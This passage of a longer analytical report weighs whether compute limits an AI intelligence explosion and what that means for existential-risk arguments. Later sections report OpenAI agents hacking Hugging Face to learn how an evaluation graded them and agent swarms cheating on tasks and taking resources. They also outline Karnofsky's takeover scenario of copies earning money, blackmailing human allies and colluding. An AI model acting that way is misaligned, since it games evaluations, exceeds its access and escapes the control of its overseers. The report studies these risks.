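Epoch AI used this formula to argue that an explosion would soon end. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used 0.7, which a 2014 study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought that a value this low would stop an explosion before AI methods had become ten times as efficient.

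In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but he thinks factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

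Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over long periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson points out that AIs that do research and think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100. A ceiling of 6 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve AI methods only six times as fast as today's staff do. Davidson argues that, with the same chips, they could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every piece of software. His view is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers, not a measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

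His best reply is that better methods reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Suppose a company has 10^25 FLOP a month for research and tests each idea by training a model of a certain ability, which takes 10^23 FLOP. It can run 100 tests a month. If its methods become ten times as efficient, training a model of the same ability takes 10^22 FLOP, and the number of tests, which was assumed to be fixed, rises to 1,000 a month.

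A sceptic can answer that the important tests are those near the scale of the largest training runs. When methods improve, a company keeps its largest run the same size and gets a more capable model from it. If that run takes 10^26 FLOP and a useful test takes 1% of that, each test takes 10^24 FLOP, and a company that could run ten a month before the improvement can still run ten a month after it. Alex Paino's warning that small tests can mislead supports this answer.

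Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier tests has fallen. If those tests were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

The historical point is weaker than it looks. In those ten years researchers could run fewer tests at 1% of the size of the largest run, but the tests grew much larger each year. If many methods help only at large scale, as the work on scale-dependent algorithms suggests, this growth kept giving researchers new improvements to find. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not have this source of improvements.

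Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. By the estimates described earlier, methods become about three to six times as efficient each year, so a 100,000-fold gain would take six to eleven years at that rate. To achieve it within a year, progress would have to stay six to eleven times as fast as now, even as ideas got harder to find. A ceiling of 5.7 on the speedup would narrowly rule this out, while a ceiling of 32 would easily allow it. The dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson therefore depends on whether σ is nearer 0.7 or 0.85, and nobody has measured σ with anything close to that precision.

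### An attempt to measure σ

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale have made the most direct attempt. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for how fast methods improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing methods, and θ is a constant. F combines research compute and labour, as in the formula above. λ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier to find as methods improve, and below 1 if they get harder to find.

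If AI systems can fully replace human researchers, methods that are twice as efficient allow twice as many copies to run, so labour grows in proportion to A. Whether the growth is then self-reinforcing depends on σ. The last column gives an example in which φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8, and compute's weight γ is 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1: explosion |
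| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.7: no explosion |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3: no explosion |

If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to A. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find, and in that case a fixed team of humans would have produced one too. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible. But they define an explosion as growth that accelerates without end, so any ceiling rules it out. A 32-fold speed-up would not meet their definition, though it could still bring decades of progress in a year.

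To estimate σ, they looked at how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was σ = 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. This means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. By this estimate, chips and people replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

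Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

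The two results can come from the same history. If wages double, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, then compute becomes 20 times cheaper relative to a researcher's time, but an experiment as large as the largest run becomes 50 times more expensive. If compute also takes a growing share of a company's budget over the same years, someone who counts FLOP will infer that the company is replacing researchers with chips, since it is spending more on the input that became cheaper. Someone who counts frontier experiments will instead infer that the company can't do without those experiments, since it is spending more on them even though they became more expensive.

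The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant for the entire decade. Once the second calculation holds training compute constant, research compute cannot vary, and the estimate of σ depends entirely on headcounts, which include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first calculation has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed its estimate enormously, which should not have happened if it described research correctly.

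Their study therefore leaves the question open. It is useful mainly because it identifies the point of disagreement, which is whether research needs FLOP or experiments that keep pace with the largest models.

### More researchers or better ones

Davidson's argument and Whitfill and Wu's both concern what happens after AI can do a researcher's whole job. Until then, even a very large AI workforce may be unable to do some of the work. In the simplest models of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

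Karthik Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks only partly replace one another. He uses σ = 0.61, which here measures substitution between tasks rather than between chips and people. The tasks left to humans then set a limit:

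greatest possible research capacity = (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

with human researchers working alone counted as 1. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises capacity only 5.9-fold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. But a company gets near that limit only if it can run enough AI labour. If its chips supply the equivalent of ten AI researchers for every human, automating 90% of the tasks raises capacity about 11-fold. Efficiency has to supply the rest.

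An explosion therefore needs progress in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli gives each a rate of return, which is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if both returns exceed 1. Using METR's time horizons and published estimates of algorithmic progress, he estimates a return of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and only 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

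When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No draw in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The disputes over how to measure algorithmic progress are therefore central to this question too.

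In this model, compute means only inference compute, the chips that run the AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model does not describe limits on experiment or training compute. The 49% estimate that the loop would sustain itself therefore assumes that experiments never slow it down, and a shortage of experiments could only lower that estimate.

### What METR found at Anthropic

These models were all based on history from before AI did much research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence so far of what happens when it does. From August to October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens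 from the company.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

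When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that some of the acceleration was not real.

Outsiders can't easily check the main result. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos, and growth at the old pace otherwise. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models' scores are included.

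METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. These two judgements matter most for the dispute about compute, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the first and METR's analysis of several bottlenecks for the second. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Its opinion is still some evidence, because it is a careful evaluator and saw the data, but readers cannot assess its argument.

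In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in two steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

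Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which did not speed up. If methods normally supply 55% of it, as in one of the estimates above, they have to improve 2.8 times as fast for the total to double:

0.45 + 0.55 × 2.8 ≈ 2.0

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on trend, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve 2.8 times as fast then takes about eight times (2.8²) as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

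She uses "ten times as much labour" to mean that every researcher gets ten days' work done each day, including the thinking and the meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the multiplier as the number of hours' work staff would need to do in each real hour, without AI tools, for the company to be as happy as it is with today's tools.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's calculation. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, and Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the gain was that large by this strict definition.

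### Whether research compute did the work

METR discounts faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but experiment compute could still have played a part. Tadepalli's article on Anthropic's acceleration argues that experiment compute explains much of what METR credits to AI.

His argument starts from incentives. If AI tools let each researcher propose and code several times as many experiments, each extra chip for running them becomes more valuable, so the company should move chips into research. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

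pace of methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour eight times as productive and research compute does not change, methods improve 3.1 times as fast (8^0.55). If research compute also grows eightfold, methods improve eight times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure lowers AI's share from 80% to 44% and attributes the other 36 percentage points to research compute.

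This argument concerns what Anthropic should have done, and there is reason to doubt that it fully did it. If productivity and research compute both grew twelvefold, methods would improve twelve times as fast and overall progress would be about seven times as fast. METR found that overall progress was about twice as fast. Either the staff greatly overrate their tools and the true productivity gain is nearer threefold, or research compute grew much less than labour did. If research compute stayed the same, a twelvefold productivity gain would make overall progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is within METR's range. Chips were also scarce and increasingly expensive in 2026, so Anthropic could not simply have bought as many as its researchers could use.

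The true share probably lies between Tadepalli's figure and METR's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing both measurements back to 2024, which would let outsiders see whether research compute rose with the acceleration.

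The two accounts also differ less about bottlenecks than they seem to. If Tadepalli is right, AI labour sped up progress because the company gave it more chips, as one would expect if experiments matter a great deal. That would make an explosion on *fixed* hardware less likely than METR's 80% figure suggests.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

If Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, the acceleration may be a one-time gain that OpenAI had already made. In that case, neither AI systems doing research nor extra chips for experiments would be the main cause.

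Parts of METR's assessment support this. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though Anthropic redacted the details. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together also fits one company catching up with the others. But METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in late 2026, not to its beginning. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster pace and AI research assistance kept it going.

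The explanations make different predictions. A company that is catching up gains speed only until it has caught up. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis of the pace of progress, predicted that improvement would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If Anthropic's progress returns to its old pace during 2027, nostalgebraist will look right. If it stays at double the old pace or rises further without a matching rise in compute, catching up will no longer explain the speed.

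### Which views of the bottleneck survive

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. In light of METR's findings, he now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress produced a very large increase in labour. He also now considers the third link a bit stronger.

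Davidson has changed his mind only slightly about the second link, the one that depends on compute. In the first version of the article, on November 12, he wrote that the result "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The result does not test the views he finds more plausible, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace.

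The table of ceilings supports the more cautious version. At ρ = −1, unlimited labour can at most double the pace at which methods improve, so that value is wrong if AI labour alone made Anthropic's methods improve 2.8 times as fast. The same speed-up needs about 17 times as much labour at ρ = −0.4, the value closest to Epoch AI's example, about 10 times as much at −0.2, and about 8 times as much at 0. The staff's own figure of 12 falls within this range, but it is much too rough to show which of these three values is right.

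Even the case against ρ = −1 is shaky. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, methods need to improve only about 1.5 times as fast, which a ceiling of 2 allows. And if Anthropic devoted twice as much compute to research as it otherwise would have, the ceiling itself rises from 2 to 4. **METR's result is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, and weak evidence about how far it can do so on a fixed stock of chips.**

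The assessment also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic's training compute had stopped growing. It grew throughout the period, so the company could keep using methods that work only in larger runs.

Forecasters have reacted more strongly than Davidson. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both.

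That forecast could come true even if compute is a serious bottleneck, because it concerns what AI can do, not how quickly progress accelerates afterwards. The size of that acceleration depends on σ. Suppose AI raises research labour from ten to a thousand times the old human level, on the same chips. At ρ = −0.4, the pace of improvement rises from 2.4 to 4.9 times the original, and the gain could easily be cancelled as new ideas become harder to find. At ρ = 0, the pace rises from 3.2 to about 32 times the original.

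## What the dispute means for the arguments for existential risk

Faster AI progress is not dangerous in itself. Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. There are several arguments that AI could cause such a catastrophe, and a limit on AI progress can badly weaken one while hardly affecting another.

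### A rapid rise to superintelligence

The oldest argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom added that the first system to go through one might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concluded that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

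Combined, the argument runs as follows, with the premises that depend on compute in bold:

1. **Developers will build an AI system that is better than people at AI research.**
2. **That system and its successors will improve AI so quickly that one of them becomes superintelligent within months.**
3. **Rival developers and governments will be too far behind to stop it.**
4. The system will pursue goals that its makers did not intend, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones.
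5. A superintelligence with such a lead could defeat all human opposition, and it would have reason to, since people might switch it off or use resources it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on the second premise than Good did. *The Problem*, an introduction they helped write (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), bases its case for the danger on the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. It points out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. By this reasoning, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as deadly if it took ten years to arrive instead of ten weeks. The extra years would help only if people used them to solve the alignment problem or stop AI development.

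### Power-seeking without an explosion

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, who made the estimate of the brain's computing power described earlier, gives an argument that puts less weight than some other writers do on very rapid progress, self-improvement or a single dominant actor. His premises concern the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

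| Premise | Probability | Depends on compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | yes |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | partly, through running costs |
| Systems with the right aims are much harder to build than ones that only look right | 40% | no |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | little |
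| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | partly, through the number of copies |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | no |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first premise requires less than it may seem to. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring power, such as engineering, military strategy or persuasion. A system could meet this definition and still be poor at much of what people do. AI already beats expert humans at persuasion in short text conversations. Someone sure that today's designs will never reach AGI could therefore still accept most of Carlsmith's argument.

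The same review found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes, but there has since been at least a partial one. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), a retrospective by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, swarms of agents also worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are good evidence that AI systems will sometimes take access that nobody meant them to have, but much weaker evidence that such behaviour could grow until people lose control, since the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

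### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that needs neither an openly hostile AI nor any single transformative advance. Only one of its main premises depends directly on compute:

1. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. **AI will do more and more of this work better or more cheaply than people can.**
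3. Competition will push organisations to replace people, including organisations that would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will pay less attention to what people want.
5. By the time most people object, they will have too little influence left to reverse the change.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think governments that don't need to tax their citizens are less responsive to them.

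*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters most for the second premise. If AI stopped improving while its judgement was still as poor as Epoch AI found in its office tests, employers would still need many workers, who would keep some bargaining power. But existing systems could continue to spread for many years, so people's loss of influence would not stop immediately.

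### A shortage of chips

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and that methods improve several times faster once a developer has an AI system that can do its research. When the rival gets such a system, the leader has already used its own for three months. The lead has grown to

lead in methods = 3 months × speed-up

The table uses three of the ceilings on speed calculated in the previous section. The last column assumes that methods normally become three times as efficient each year.

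| Speed-up | Lead, in progress at the old pace | Leader's efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1.7-fold |
| 5.7 | 17 months | 4.8-fold |
| 32 | 8 years | about 6,600-fold |

A rival with five times as many chips could make up for the 4.8-fold advantage, but no rival could make up for the 6,600-fold one. A severe compute bottleneck therefore weakens the claim that one system would gain a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that research runs at full speed from the first day and that nobody steals or copies the leader's methods. But a shortage of chips also keeps the number of serious competitors small, and a rival that stole the methods could do little with them without chips to run them on.

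The dispute affects Carlsmith's argument mainly through its first premise. If a lasting shortage of computing power lowered the probability of that premise from 65% to 30% and changed nothing else, his overall risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.4%. Part of that drop would only be risk postponed beyond 2070, where his estimate stops. A delay would reduce the risk more lastingly if researchers used it to make alignment easier.

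Gradual disempowerment depends on the compute needed to run AI, because employers compare the price of running it with a wage. An H100 working at 20% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A system that needs 10^15 operations per second to work at human speed would use 2.5 of these chips, which would cost $7.50 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. If it needs 10^17, the price is $750 an hour, and few employers would replace anyone. But if running costs fell threefold a year, as in the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, $750 would become $7.50 in a little over four years, so the higher compute requirement would delay the replacement of workers more than prevent it.

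### A missing idea

If advanced AI requires a new idea, developers may make little progress for years while they keep buying chips. Good's own paper is consistent with this view, since he thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. When somebody finds the idea, the hardware to use it on a large scale will already be installed. This is usually called a *hardware overhang*, a stock of existing compute far larger than the new method needs.

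At 20% of their rated speed, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 perform roughly 7 × 10^20 operations per second in total. The number of human-level systems they could run depends on how much computation each one takes:

| Operations per second for one copy at human speed | Copies OpenAI's chips could run |
|---|---|
| 10^14 (top of Byrnes's range) | 7 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain) | 700,000 |
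| 3 × 10^17 (median forecast on Metaculus) | 2,300 |
| 10^20 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the first human-level AI would be a rare and expensive machine, and people would have time to study it before there were many. In the top row, a single company could run millions of human-level AIs as soon as it had trained the first one, without buying any more chips, so governments that watched only chip sales would get no warning.

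The longer a new idea takes to arrive, the larger the possible jump. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, an idea that arrives four years later can use about 39 times as much computing power. The view that current AI is a dead end usually sounds reassuring, but it can therefore imply a more sudden change later. The larger jump depends on investors continuing to pay for data centers despite disappointing results. If they stopped, the overhang would shrink as the old chips wore out.

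The missing idea may also be many small ones. Developers would then apply each improvement as they found it, as they have mostly done so far, and no large overhang would build up. The Transformer is the closest to an exception, but even its advantage over older networks appeared gradually, as training runs grew.

A sudden discovery would make several of Carlsmith's premises more likely at once. Millions of copies of the new AI could be at work before anyone had learned from the mistakes of a few, and if the design needed little compute, many other people could soon build it too. The effect on gradual disempowerment would be different, because people would keep more of the work and the influence that comes with it until the discovery, but might then lose both quickly rather than gradually.

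### How many copies one training run could support

An overhang can also arise without any new idea, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations and producing one token about 2N, so the compute that trained the model can produce

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

Consider a model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 80 trillion tokens. These are invented numbers, but they give 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The same amount of compute would produce 240 trillion tokens. A person speaks about 150 words, or 200 tokens, a minute. If thinking goes at the speed of speech, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 24 million tokens, so the chips could produce

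240 trillion ÷ 24 million = 10 million working years

of human-speed thought. If training lasted three months, the same chips could run about 9 million copies day and night for the next three.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. His total is much higher mainly because he assumed a training run about a thousand times larger than Astra's. Dario Amodei expects something similar on a smaller scale, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used for training could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100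 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, might slow them down.

The figure of ten million years rests on generous assumptions, including that a model needs no more tokens for a piece of work than a person needs words. Reasoning models often try many approaches that fail, and the o3 preview at its high-compute setting cost about $4,500 for each puzzle of a kind that most people solve in minutes. If a model needs 100 tokens for each word a person would need, the total falls to 100,000 years. Memory limits also tend to make chips less efficient at producing text than at training. If the difference is fivefold, the total falls further, to 20,000 years.

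The developer must also still have the chips. A company that had rented them and spent its whole budget on training might be unable to run many copies at first, though a model that could do most jobs would presumably attract new money quickly. A developer could run more copies of a smaller model trained for longer. If the model had a tenth of the parameters but used the same training compute, the chips could produce ten times as many tokens.

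*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such enormous numbers. That seems right for some dangers. A few thousand tireless expert hackers could do great harm, though they would be a poor substitute for a country's workforce.

### Missing facts and hard problems

A shortage of information most weakens the claim that a superintelligence could defeat all human opposition. Suppose a system with the wrong goals wants a new kind of weapon, and developing it takes three successive two-month rounds of laboratory tests. The system needs at least six months, however fast it thinks. During that time it has to order materials and get people or robots to do the work, and somebody may notice. If chaos also makes events hard to predict, the system can't plan every step in advance and will sometimes have to improvise where its opponents can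 see.

Missing information is a better defence against exotic new technology than against hacking or fraud, which require few new facts. A system looking for a weakness in a program can run its own copy of the program and test thousands of attacks in an afternoon. It can also gain power by buying or stealing things that already exist, or by persuading people to hand them over. The need for information weakens Carlsmith's argument less than Bostrom's, because many systems seeking power over decades would have time to collect the facts they lacked.

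A shortage of information can even make gradual disempowerment more likely. AI agents can do more than they can do reliably, and Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He compares the agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which became reliable through the kind of slow road testing described earlier. By June 2026 the taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He expects that making other AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, which worries him more than a rebellion. A company that needs years of workplace experience to improve its AI has to keep the AI in workplaces for those years, and by the end many organisations may be unable to manage without it.

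Some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. It may be unable to break a sound cipher, for example, which would help people defend themselves. But as the chess ratings showed, diminishing returns offer little reassurance in a contest, because the stronger side only has to beat its opponent. Gradual disempowerment hardly depends on solving hard problems, because an AI system can take over routine office work without making a discovery. Alignment may itself be a hard problem, in which case a limit on what AI can solve would also limit how much AI could help people make it safe.

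### From intelligence to power

A system far more intelligent than any person might still have little power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues, much as Chollet did, that people owe their power mostly to the society around them, where they share what they learn and build on it over generations.

On this view, a single AI system somewhat cleverer than the best scientist would still be far weaker than a large organisation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. High intelligence also brings people only modest rewards. Grace cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust matter too, and AI systems may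 have little of any of them. Any pay for their work would normally go to their owners.

Karnofsky's answer is that AI systems don't have to be cleverer than skilled people if there are enough of them. This turns Grace's point around. If power comes from large groups that cooperate and share knowledge, millions of copies that have read most of what people have written might form such a group. Her example gives a sense of the numbers. A hundred thousand people working for three years come to 300,000 working years. By the generous calculation above, the chips behind one large training run could supply 33 times as much work. By the cautious one, they could supply about a fifteenth. **Whether one developer's AI systems amount to a clever employee or to a society depends heavily on how much compute each copy needs.**

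A large number of AI copies would not be enough on its own. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so ten million of them may all make the same mistake. They would also need machines and people to do anything physical. Karnofsky thinks they could earn money online, recruit human allies by paying or blackmailing them, and have those allies rent servers that nobody would think to shut down. He doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would protect people, since the AIs might side with each other.

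The argument depends heavily on that last step, which Karnofsky doesn't try to prove. He asks what would happen if AI systems around the world were already working together to overthrow humanity, and puts off the question of why they would. The incidents of 2026 show that agents from one company can cooperate without permission, but not that systems from rival companies would join a common cause or that most of the copies would be working for themselves. Grace points out that nearly all AI work might go to the tasks people assign, leaving too little for a serious bid for power.

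Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that Grace's objections have either been answered already or disappear if the argument changes slightly. Her point about individual intelligence does disappear if the argument refers to "a population of systems more capable than the people trying to control them" instead of "a system cleverer than any person". Her doubts about how much of the work would serve the AIs' own ends are harder to answer this way. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

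### Limited capability as the main protection

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

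The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

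If limited capability keeps the risk low, it matters a great deal what limits it. If the limit is chips, the protection will weaken as companies build data centers, which outsiders can at least count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of compute, which Amodei considers ordinary business. If the limit is a missing idea, one discovery inside a company could remove the protection without outsiders seeing anything. If the limit is a lack of practical experience, the protection shrinks a little each time a customer gives an AI agent more to do.

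Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Judging one model too weak to cause a catastrophe therefore gives only limited reassurance about a larger one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control, even for the next few months. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to work on safety after the summer's incidents. She also notes that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has good aims or has just learned to pass them.

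## Whether limiting computing power would limit the risk

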